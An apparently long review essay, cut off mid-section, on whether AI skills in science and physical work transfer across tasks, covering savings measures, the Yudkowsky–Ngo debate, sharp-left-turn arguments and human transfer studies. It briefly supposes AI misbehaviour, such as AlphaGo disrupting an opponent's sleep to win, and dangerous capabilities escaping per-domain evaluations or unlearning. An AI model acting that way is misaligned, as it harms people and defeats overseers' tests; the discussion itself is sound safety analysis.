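# Do skills in science and precise physical work transfer across tasks in AI systems?

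## What transfer of skill means and how it is tested

Transfer of skill is the effect that training on one task has on how well, or how quickly, a learner does another. Psychologists have debated transfer in people for a century, and machine-learning researchers now measure it in AI systems. It matters in practice once these systems do science or precise physical work. Suppose one company trains a model to design enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and another trains a robot to assemble electronics. Each company knows what it trained its system to do, but not what else the system can now do. The enzyme model might also be able to design toxins, or it might fail on any protein unlike those in its training data. The robot might be able to handle laboratory glassware, or it might fail when given a different plug.

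There are roughly three views on how far these skills transfer. The first is that a system uses one shared ability for many tasks, so a system that is good at work on enzymes already has most of the skill it needs for engines. The second is that the skills are separate, so a system that has learned to work on enzymes would have to learn anything else from the beginning. The third is that tasks share some parts, such as planning, causal modelling (working out what a change would cause) and error correction, but each task also needs its own knowledge and practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who have debated the risks of advanced AI at length, disagree partly about how much the shared parts matter.

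The mixed view is hard to test unless it lists the parts of a skill, because almost any result fits a vague version. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, list four parts for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools: picking the right next goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping to the overall requirement while working on a detail, and checking that the work is really done. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and documents, none of which involved software engineering. The model first learned to imitate another model's successful attempts, then went through reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score in its own attempts. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test that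 asks for repairs to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Checking one's work is therefore at least a plausible candidate for a habit that transfers from office work to software engineering.

### Distance between tasks

Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. It is negative when earlier training makes someone worse at a new task, as when a driver used to a manual gearbox tries to press the clutch in an automatic car, which has none. Researchers also classify transfer by how similar the tasks are. Near transfer is to a task that closely resembles the trained one, and far transfer is to a task that resembles it little. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the examples of algebra helping with geometry for near transfer and algebra helping with Chinese for far transfer.

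The distance between two tasks is hard to define outside clear examples like those. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions that matter for transfer and argues against giving a single figure for "the" far-transfer effect. Rennie and Astle (2025), in *Up, down, and all around?*, note that psychology still has no generally accepted way to say how near two tasks are. In their experiment, volunteers memorised an array of coloured arrows and then judged how one arrow had changed. Some practised judging its colour and others its orientation, in tasks that were otherwise the same. Everyone improved at the task they practised, but practice on one did not help with the other, and there were some signs of negative transfer. Resemblance alone is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and researchers have to measure whether a toxin is "near" an enzyme for a given model.

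### Savings

The natural measure of transfer is savings, the percentage by which earlier training reduces the training a new task requires. In an invented example, a robot needs 200 demonstrations (recorded examples of somebody doing the task) to learn task B from scratch, but only 80 after training on task A. The savings are (200 − 80) / 200, or 60%. A second copy of the robot trains for just as long on task C, which is unrelated to B, and then needs 150 demonstrations to learn B, a saving of 25%. Training on A in particular therefore accounts for only 35 of the 60 percentage points. The other 25 would have come from training on more or less any task, because the robot would still have learned how its arm responds and how to read its cameras.

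If the robot could do B without any training examples of it, which researchers call zero-shot performance, the savings would be 100%. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes two other measures, the "jumpstart" (how much better the learner is at the very start of the new task) and asymptotic performance (how good it is in the end). These can disagree, because a head start may have disappeared by the end of training. The same survey also raises the question of whether to count the training on A. If A took 500 demonstrations, learning A and then B takes 580, far more than the 200 needed to learn B directly. A developer who only wants B should count those 500. Someone who picks up a system that was already trained on A for commercial reasons can leave them out, and that seems the right way to count for questions of misuse.

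For language models the counterpart of savings goes back to Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They compared models that saw only Python code with models that went through pretraining (a first, broad round of training) on ordinary text, followed by fine-tuning (later training on narrower data) on Python. They then asked how much additional Python the first sort of model would have needed to do equally well. With little fine-tuning data, the answer followed a simple formula:

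T = 19,000 · F^0.18 · N^0.38

Here T is the amount of Python that the text pretraining replaced and F is the amount used in fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Doubling the model's size raises T by about 30%, while doubling the fine-tuning data raises it by only about 13%. The proportion of data saved therefore depends on more than which two tasks are involved. It rises with model size and falls as data on the new task increases. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining replaced roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the model saw, a saving of about 99.9%. Very small models with plenty of Python did worse after pretraining than without it, and never caught up. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and it is an example of negative transfer.

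That 99.9% corresponds to the 60% in the invented example, not to the 35 points. The comparison is with a model trained from scratch, and the study did not pretrain any model for an equally long time on something unrelated to code.

### Why the control matters

Gobet and Sala pooled studies of people trained in working-memory exercises, video games, music or chess, covering 21,968 participants. Before adjustment, the training improved performance on distant tasks by 0.12 standard deviations. When they kept only studies with an active control group, which did some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was 0.00. Near transfer remained after the same adjustments. An active control group has the same practice with the tests, motivation and general alertness as the trained group, so any remaining difference should come from the content of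 the training.

A model's score can rise after training for reasons unrelated to what the training was meant to teach. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, using RL with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard problem set, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Nearly three quarters of the apparent benefit of learning from right answers therefore did not depend on the answers being right. Other model families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse, and researchers have not settled why Qwen behaves differently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers one clue from a second set of problems that had not leaked into the training data. The small gain there came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests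 that the model had only become better at presenting answers in the expected form.

This makes the office-work result look less solid. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they had one model, one training run and no matched comparison, and that greater persistence or better instruction-following could explain part of the gain. The imitation stage could also explain part of it, since the model trained on 3,000 attempts by a different system, Kimi K2.6, and may have copied that system's general working habits. Training for equally long on short, simple tasks, with the same teacher, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

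Experiments with the control in place are found only for much simpler tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to add numbers of up to 16 digits. This training alone did not carry over to longer numbers. When the network also practised two components of addition on numbers of up to 32 digits, adding digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, it could often add the longer numbers too. As a control, the network instead practised a task with the same layout that only required copying out the first number. This did not help, so exposure to long inputs alone was not the cause. The effect was fragile, however, and varied a good deal between five runs that differed only in the network's random starting values.

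### Four kinds of evidence

Clean experiments of this sort are rare for large systems, so the case for or against shared skill rests on evidence of four kinds.

The most plentiful evidence for transfer is that models that are better at chemistry tend to be better at law and programming too. But these gains may have a common cause. A laboratory that buys more computing power and more data of every sort will see many scores go up even if the model learns each subject separately. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes generality, a model's average performance over a range of tasks, from realism, the claim that a single inner property produces that performance. A model can perform well on average without any such property. The paper also observes that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, correlate poorly with people's preferences among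 models. Its argument that no single property could produce general performance is weaker. It rests on an imagined robot that plays handball, badminton and polo, and it assumes that the three sports make incompatible demands, which a believer in shared skill would deny. Still, the paper is right that broad scores alone do not settle whether skill transfers.

A more direct method is to train on A and test on B. However, B may already be in the pretraining data, in which case training on A only brings out what the model had already seen. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a comparable Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with both model families, found the same difference between them, and attributes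 it to such contamination. Robot tests have a similar problem.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stray Python in their text might account for their result. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of the text, so they mixed in another 0.3%. If they had only been measuring hidden Python, the effective amount should have doubled. It grew 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text. The test is not quite conclusive, because the same result means that a little Python helps a lot when mixed with text, so a smaller hidden amount might have produced much of the effect. Another approach is to test on material that the model cannot have seen. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used biographies from a fictional universe and mathematics papers that postdate the model's training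 data. He estimated a "transfer gap", the part of the difficulty that would remain however much pretraining one did. The gap was 2.57 for the fictional biographies but only 0.17 for the new mathematics papers. A collection of company emails that was in the pretraining data had a larger gap than the papers, 0.60, so having seen the text before is evidently not the only thing that makes a task easy.

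Researchers can also look for parts of the network that different tasks share. Cai and colleagues found that transfer coincided with the reuse of the same attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the input, though they call this initial evidence. But sharing parts across tasks does not prove that a network is competent at each one. For example, a network might represent molecules in the same way for designing enzymes and for designing toxins, yet still lack something that designing toxins requires.

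The last method is to remove one capability and see which others are lost with it. If deleting knowledge of viruses also ruins a model's ordinary biology, the two presumably depend on something shared. But a model may stop answering questions about viruses while keeping most of what it needs to answer them, and in that case the survival of its other abilities doesn't show that they are separate. Savings can also help show whether the removal worked, because an ability that comes back after a handful of examples was never fully removed.

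### What depends on the answer for safety

Evidence about transfer of skill concerns only what a system can do (its capabilities), not what it tends to do (its inclinations). A system may have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm if used, without any inclination to use it.

Whether skills transfer affects whether developers and governments can test and restrict AI systems one domain at a time. If skills are separate, this approach works, because an enzyme model that never trained on toxins would lack skill with them, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a real safeguard. If there is one shared skill, passing tests for every listed danger is little evidence about the unlisted ones, and restricting one subject removes some facts but leaves the system able to work them out again. On the mixed view, the answer depends on how much skill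 transfers and where it comes from, and the two figures from the invented example are useful for different decisions. The 60% matters for assessing the danger of a system that already does A, because a misuser benefits from the whole head start, whether it came from A or from training in general. Someone deciding whether to forbid training on A should look at the 35 points, because developers who trained on C instead would still get the other 25. The 80 demonstrations that remain may take only an afternoon on a robot arm, but they may be most of the difficulty if each one is an experiment with a live virus.

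## The argument from human engineers, and the replies to it

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but someone who has watched both animals can imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it. People do well in many fields that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that very different kinds of work may rely on the same abilities. If so, an AI system that becomes very good at one kind of work may become good at others too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued along these lines since at least 2008. He debated the matter in typed conversations on 5 and 8 September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was working on governance. Ngo thought that an AI system could more easily be good at one kind of work without being good at others.

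Yudkowsky asked people who summarise the exchange not to call any of his points the main one, since what he talks about depends on what the other person doubts. The argument about engineers is one of several he made. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humans design cars and have landed on the Moon, although natural selection never favoured anyone for skill at either. Chimpanzees, with brains about a third the size, do nothing comparable.
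2. The human brain has no special part for each of these jobs. It has a visual cortex and a cerebellum but, as Yudkowsky put it, no "Car Design Cortex".
3. The jobs must therefore have many subproblems in common, however different they look, and humans must be better than chimpanzees at those subproblems.
4. When training pushes a system to solve a hard enough problem, it will usually arrive at one set of methods that works for many subproblems before it arrives at a separate method for each.
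5. A system trained until it is very good at one hard job will therefore tend to be good at others, or nearly so, including jobs that nobody trained it to do.

The first three steps compare species, so the argument doesn't depend on whether people who are good at French also tend to be good at mathematics.

Steering a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear illustrate step 3. All three require fast movements and constant correction of errors, so a better cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, would improve them all at once. An ancient Greek who had never heard of the cerebellum would have seen little in common between them. The full list of shared subproblems is presumably much longer, and nobody has written it out.

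Even if the first three steps are right, they don't show that a good toolmaker can already build rockets. No human can design a car without training. Engineers study for years, and they start from knowledge that other people accumulated over centuries. The human case is therefore evidence of savings, meaning that a human brain needs far less training to become an engineer than a chimpanzee's would (if a chimpanzee could manage it at all). The distinction matters for AI because a system that could learn a dangerous skill quickly poses a different problem from one that already has it.

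### Red cars and blue cars

To explain step 5, Yudkowsky imagined a system that drives red cars. Its developers never trained it on blue cars, but it can drive them anyway, because steering and braking are the same whatever the colour. The developers could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't produce an excellent driver of red cars that is unable to drive blue ones just by leaving blue cars out of the training. He accepted that someone could in principle build such a system on purpose, but claimed that the first good red-car driver that ordinary training produces will probably drive blue cars as well.

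The paint example illustrates the claim but does not support it, because everyone already knows that paint has no effect on driving. At the other extreme, a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is no closer to recognising cats in photographs. The disagreement is about where pairs of tasks such as designing enzymes and designing toxins fall between these extremes.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a better example on 8 September. Ngo suggested an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky replied that if somebody describes the actual world to it, it will plan for that world without further training. That seems right as a claim about ability. It would be zero-shot transfer, and the difference between a hypothetical situation and a real one sounds as though it should matter, unlike the colour of a car.

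Yudkowsky also argued that most pairs of tasks are closer than they look. People can see that ships and anvils are different, but they can't see the mental work that sailors and smiths have in common. In another conversation from the same late-2021 series, Yudkowsky compared this to looking at a watch. The two hands move at different rates and seem unconnected until someone opens the case and finds that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. Nobody fully understood how general intelligence works, so some of the shared parts must still have been unknown, and learning about them would make tasks look more alike. Yudkowsky argued that an estimate of how close tasks are should already include this change, because its direction is predictable.

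This is a reasonable correction as long as new knowledge does tend to point that way. Ngo had a counterexample. He had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AI would improve suddenly because humans had. When he looked into how humans came to differ from chimpanzees, he concluded that a sharp change in culture was part of the cause, and that AI training would have no equivalent. Learning more had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages of its own, since developers can run more and more of it, whereas brains can't be enlarged or joined together. That may be true, but it is a new argument about AI and doesn't support the claim that learning more always moves people in one direction.

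Yudkowsky also saw some evidence in AI itself. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many different things after a single kind of training on text. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AI generalises even more than he had told Hanson it would. However, GPT-3's training text covered an enormous range of subjects, so its range of abilities does not show how much it would have learned about one subject from text about another.

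### Where Yudkowsky expected less transfer

Yudkowsky did not claim that every impressive ability brings the others with it. In the September conversations he readily agreed that AI systems already outperformed humans at quite a few tasks without anything like a human range of abilities. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human players at the board game Go but had no means of learning about telephones or people. It could not have phoned its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep, even though that might have helped it win.

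His explanation was that some tasks can be done with what he called shallow methods. A shallow system has memorised a vast number of patterns and tends to fail on examples slightly outside its training data, while a deep one has methods that still work on unfamiliar problems. He thought shallow methods might be enough to prove formal theorems. A system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, by memorising patterns from practice against itself and searching through huge numbers of possible steps, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view didn't rule it out. He expected skill at theorem-proving to transfer to other tasks more slowly than most skills, and only at higher levels of ability.

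Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science was different. One, which Ngo guessed, was that people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, while a computer can check a formal proof. Another was that scientists make up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to have a model of the world. The last was that scientists plan experiments. They have to find a setup whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true, which requires predicting the effects of their own actions. A system that can do this already has much of what it needs to bring about other effects in the world.

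Yudkowsky made an exception for science that only analyses existing data. For example, a system that studies results from a particle collider it did not build or run does not have to plan interventions. He called this more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than active science. He thought training might still produce an active scientist by accident if that happened to be a simple way to do the job.

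This gives a rough way to predict how far a system's skill will spread. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's specialist system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solves a well-defined problem using existing data. Ngo asked Yudkowsky how that differs from designing nanotechnology, by which they meant molecular machines that could, for example, assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanotechnology involved no new kind of mental challenge, people could perhaps do it safely with the next version of AlphaFold, but he didn't believe they could. He later added that AlphaFold lacked the necessary concepts and had no means of inventing them.

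### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepted that people who don't know how a mind works may overlook what different abilities share. But he pointed out that they can also make the opposite mistake, because people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be much too confident that any thinking being must both see and hear. So we can't conclude from our ignorance alone whether our estimates of transfer are too low or too high.

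Ngo also objected to treating abilities as things that a system either has or lacks. He said that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics to people moving around in physical bodies. A system could likewise have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about what its actions will cause, depending on its training data, and he said that good science needs less of this ability than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery. He said that making a single dose of an mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been almost as hard as making a hundred million, because even one dose requires the whole technology.

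Both of them could be right about different tasks. Making a vaccine has a high fixed cost, but each dose is then cheap. If learning to plan experiments similarly takes most of its effort at the start, a system that can plan one experiment can plan nearly any. But an AI might instead learn to plan only one familiar type of experiment, in one laboratory, with a fixed set of instruments. Yudkowsky himself described something close to this when he spoke of reasoning about causes within a single preprogrammed domain. He also suggested that a system that has only memorised such patterns would fail if given an example slightly outside its training data, and Ngo roughly agreed. A similar test for a system that plans experiments could be to change the laboratory and see how much retraining it needs.

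Ngo's most concrete reply was that an AI might lack abilities that its training never rewards. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might become excellent at understanding the data. But if left running for a month, it might forget what it was doing, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its training didn't require. Ngo thought that self-modelling, such as a system's knowledge that it is an AI in training, might be missing for the same reason. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but he doubted that an AI would acquire one by accident.

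Yudkowsky answered with a case in which a model had exceeded a limit from its training. As he recalled, researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and found that it could use about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension. Yudkowsky said that a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him either, and Ngo said it would surprise him a little. Reading a longer text is near transfer, so the example doesn't show that an agent trained on three-day projects could keep a three-month project on course. That also takes the ability to notice that a plan has failed and to replace it.

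The disagreement about step 4 was more fundamental. On 5 September Ngo pointed out that people can't inherit what their parents learned, because genes carry too little information. Each child has to learn about the world from scratch, so selection strongly favoured the ability to learn new things. A neural network keeps what it has learned as training continues, so it is under less pressure to develop that ability. Yudkowsky agreed that this pressure was one reason humans generalise.

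On 8 September Ngo suggested applying this to an AI that designs nanotechnology by comparing how much extra reward it would get from starting to understand people with how much it would get from becoming better at nanotechnology. If understanding people adds very little, training will not teach it much about them. Yudkowsky objected that human abilities did not arise that way. Our ancestors had more children because they chipped stone axes and outwitted rivals, not because they ran nuclear power stations, yet the same genes later made nuclear power possible. Ngo replied that this happens only when a learner has to learn new goals in every generation. The conversation then moved on, although the two views probably differ most on this point. If Ngo is right, a system with one fixed task and plenty of data could become superb at that task without acquiring many other abilities.

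Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could design nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, using a set of specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn new fields. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He noted that no animal had evolved to smelt iron and make itself iron claws, though they would be useful, which suggests that some jobs are out of reach for specialised instincts. Ngo replied that some things engineers find trivial, such as spinning wheels, are very hard for evolution to produce. Specialised abilities might also go much further with a little help, which people could provide for a limited AI.

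### What each predicted about AI and science

The further conversation included several forecasts. Ngo and Yudkowsky used "village idiot" to mean a person of very low ability, and Ngo later defined it as someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence.

| Question | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do research better than the least able people before it becomes fully general? | Yes. It would be odd if its limits fell in the narrow gap between such people and Einstein. | Probably not. He suspected that its limits lay below even the "village idiot". |
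| What will GPT-3's successors do in science? | GPT-4 might plausibly reason about abstract science better than a 10th-percentile person. | GPT-4 will not write sound, correct papers, and a GPT-5 of the same design with more layers probably won't either. |
| Can shallow methods master mathematics? | Yes, as with Go, though new techniques will be necessary. | Mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. |
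| Can shallow methods invent nanotechnology before general AI arrives? | People will find cleverer and cleverer ways to get more of the work out of narrow systems. | Very unlikely, though he could imagine being surprised. |

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed more than they had expected to. Both thought that AI would master mathematics before science. Ngo also said that going through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's view more convincing to him, but made him expect general AI to arrive later.

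Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test on which they would bet differently. Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky said this would be unfair to GPT-3, which had learned from things like online arguments and not from a textbook and a quiz. He would not accept passing peer review as a test either, because he thought journals publish a great deal of work that adds nothing. Even if a future model could debate an economics professor competently by using arguments it had read, he would still say it could not do science. Ngo replied that new arguments are hard to verify, and that most professors may never have produced one.

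A larger difficulty is that even correct science from an AI would not have settled the dispute. Yudkowsky tried to imagine people five years later using shallow methods to produce real scientific papers. He thought such a system would probably have learned so many shallow things that they added up to something deep. Ngo could consider the same system a specialist. The papers alone can't show who is right. Somebody would have to test the system on work its training did not cover, and compare it with a system trained for equally long on something else. The five years end in late 2026, and the research agents now in use are the obvious candidates for such a test.

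### From evolution to machine training

Steps 1 to 3 describe what natural selection produced, and step 4 assumes that machine training works in a similar way. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the conversations, defended this assumption in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually have an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He writes that humans reached the Moon without first going through generations in which the worst rocket engineers died out. Soares calls the change a "sharp left turn" and doesn't think it requires an AI to improve its own design. He also argues that an AI's good behaviour will not carry over as well as its abilities do, but that claim concerns its inclinations rather than its skills.

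Soares also makes an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He argues that many kinds of training reward the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with different starting points end up learning them, much as people who trade apples and people who trade coins end up with the same arithmetic. This is plausible for broad training, where the same lesson is useful in many tasks. The argument is weaker for a system with only one task, since a trick that works only on that task would earn just as much reward.

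Pope (2023) explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* why evolution is also a poor guide to AI. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only slow changes in the genes remain. Humans got around this by passing knowledge on through culture. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

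On this account, human abilities took off because people had been learning all along and what they learned was no longer lost. AI developers don't waste learning this way, since they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable gain to make from keeping learning that would otherwise be lost. He also thinks that people acquired their wide range of skills because culture kept extending their "training data", not because of some small change to the brain. AI should therefore not suddenly become more general unless its training data also becomes broader.

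This is a good objection to the idea that AI must become general all at once, but a weaker one to shared skill. Culture can only widen the range of a brain that can learn from it, and the argument from engineers was about why human brains can. Pope's view does lead to a useful prediction, though. If ability follows data, a model trained only on enzymes should stay narrow however good it becomes, and a model trained on most of the written record should have a wide range simply because its training data covers nearly everything. On Yudkowsky's view, enough skill at a demanding task should produce some breadth even when the data is narrow.

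Pope names two other ways AI might improve quickly. AI systems could do AI research, or they could collect new data themselves, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. In the second case, he expects experiments to limit progress, because a system would still need data from any new field it entered.

Steven Byrnes disagrees with this last point in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training and prefers to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime. He tells a story about a demigod called Ev, who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev chose the brain's learning method and its basic drives, such as hunger and pain, and tested the design in Africa. When she comes back today, the design is the same, but people have invented spacecraft, video games and contraception.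 The story leaves out natural selection, but a fixed learning method still leads to skills that its designer never planned.

Byrnes thinks this kind of progress has three ingredients: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. He says Pope accounts only for passing on ideas, which language models can also do. Selection is harder. A Go program learns from who wins, and an AI that proves theorems can use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Human mathematicians built their subject without one, because they could tell which ideas made sense. Byrnes calls this ability discernment and says people can use it in any field.

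Discernment also determines how much a scientist learns from an experiment. Byrnes notes that in any field some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that the data they need is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly. He is right that counting an AI's experiments would be a bad way to estimate what it knows. He has less support for the idea that discernment is a single ability that works in every field. He himself raises the objection that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made little progress, and he accepts that there is some truth in it. Good judgement in mathematics may depend on years of practising mathematics, and studies of how people's skills transfer are a better guide to this than the history of science.

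Writing soon after OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, Byrnes judged that public AI models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake during a task, but they did not permanently correct what they knew. He expected that later systems would, and that the change would probably be more gradual than a single training run. If he is right, the most important thing to measure is whether a system can work out how to make progress in an unfamiliar field, and the number of fields it already knows matters less.

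### Competence assembled from specialist services

All these arguments assume that broad ability has to be inside one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or checking a design. Some of the services do AI research and develop a new service when no existing one can do a job. The collection can do almost anything, or soon learn to, although no single system has to be general.

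Drexler thinks the human example is misleading because a person uses the same brain to learn and to do the work. AI developers can separate the two. A training process may be able to produce systems for many different jobs, while each finished system does one job and learns nothing more. Step 3 could then be true of people but only weak evidence about AI, since a person's abilities must all fit in one brain, while an industry can spread them across many systems.

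Ngo similarly suggested in the further conversation that people who lack good enough simulations for one narrow system could train another narrow system to provide them. Yudkowsky replied that this fails where data is scarce. If real tests are expensive and there are too few examples to train the first system, there are also too few to train a second system to generate more. This is a serious problem for Drexler's proposal in laboratory biology and precise physical work, where each example takes time and materials, but less serious in programming, where a computer can run a test in seconds.

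Drexler also leaves open how general the research services would need to be. To develop a service for an unfamiliar field, they would have to find out what the job requires, collect the right data and recognise a good result, which is close to what Byrnes means by working out something new. Drexler can answer that research can also be divided into limited jobs. But even then, a collection of services could have a dangerous capability that none of them has alone. If one service designs proteins, another plans laboratory work and a third orders materials, an evaluator who tests each separately might not find that capability.

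## How far skill at making things carries over in people

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether practice at one task makes people better at others, and have found that it does so mostly when the tasks closely resemble each other. One might expect practice to carry over more widely if very different jobs share many of the same subproblems, as in the argument from human engineers.

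### Lines, weights and letters

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports one of the earliest experiments on transfer. A few people practised estimating lengths, areas and weights, and were told the right answer after each guess. One volunteer, W., practised on lines 0.5 to 1.5 inches long until the errors fell to 22% of their starting level, but W.'s total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Another, T., improved about as much on the short lines and not at all on the long ones. Practice with weights of 40 to 120 grams carried over better for W., whose average error on everyday objects of similar weight, such as a cup and a pack of cards, fell from 47 grams to 18. T.'s fell only from 22.6 to 19.9.

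In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after, they searched for other pairs of letters, for misspelled words and for capital As. Speed carried over more readily than accuracy, and accuracy improved most when the new pair of letters included an *s* or an *e*. Thorndike and Woodworth explained this by suggesting that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share what they called identical elements. For example, someone who has practised looking for *s* will still be looking for *s* in the new task, and will move their eyes across the page in the same way. They admitted that the experiments were rough, with few volunteers and with pages that were not equally difficult before and after training.

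An identical element can be an idea as well as a habit. A volunteer called N. had to estimate areas in square centimetres, knowing little more than how centimetres convert to inches. Her average error on four of the smaller test shapes was 22.7 square centimetres. It fell to 8.8 after she spent two minutes looking at samples of known size, and then to 6.0 after 28 rounds of practice on rectangles. Most of her improvement therefore came from learning how big a square centimetre is, which is useful for judging any shape. Engineering has many such ideas. Someone who understands leverage can use it in a crane or a pair of scissors, so learning a principle may help with more tasks than hours of practice on one machine.

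### Chess, music and memory exercises

Later experiments, involving thousands of people, have often tested whether a demanding activity improves thinking in general. Gobet and Sala's overall figure of zero for far transfer combines several kinds of training. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, gives the results for each kind. The figures below are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

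| Training | Tested on | All studies | Active control groups only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory exercises | Other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory exercises | Distant tasks, such as reasoning and language | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music lessons | Other mental and school tests | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess lessons | Other mental and school tests | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

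Each kind of training follows the same pattern as the overall figure. The evidence is much stronger for memory exercises than for chess, because 70 far-transfer comparisons for memory exercises had active control groups and only three for chess did. The plausible range for chess is −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit is still possible.

These results fit the idea of identical elements fairly well. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) pooled results from 2,375 children and found that gains on memory tasks were proportional to the test's similarity to the training. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies of one commercial memory programme and found effects close to zero on abilities very different from those trained.

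But it matters for the argument about engineers that none of this training taught people to make anything, and that the researchers tested people straight afterwards. Those tests measured what people could already do, not how quickly they could learn something new. A chess player who starts a carpentry course might learn faster than other beginners without being any better on the first day. The human case is supposed to be evidence of savings, which these studies did little to measure.

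### One kind of reasoning for many tools

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues think that people use the same reasoning about physical objects when they use tools, make tools and build things. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use* sets out this idea, called the technical reasoning hypothesis. The reasoning is causal, because it predicts what an action will do to an object, and analogical, because people apply what they understood in one situation to another.

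To cut an apple, a person needs something sharp and harder than the apple, such as a knife or a piece of broken glass. They choose an object and imagine it moving through the apple. *Pantomime of tool use* distinguishes this reasoning from motor control, a separate system that works out how to move the hand. If the hypothesis is right, surgery and watchmaking share the ability to work out which physical action is needed, but this gives no reason to expect a surgeon's steady hands to help with watchmaking.

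Much of the evidence comes from people with apraxia of tool use, a difficulty with tools that often follows damage to the left side of the brain. *The cognitive and neural bases of human tool use* (Osiurak and Massen, 2014) describes patients who light a candle correctly and then try to smoke it. Others choose the wrong tool or rub a hammer against a nail instead of hitting it.

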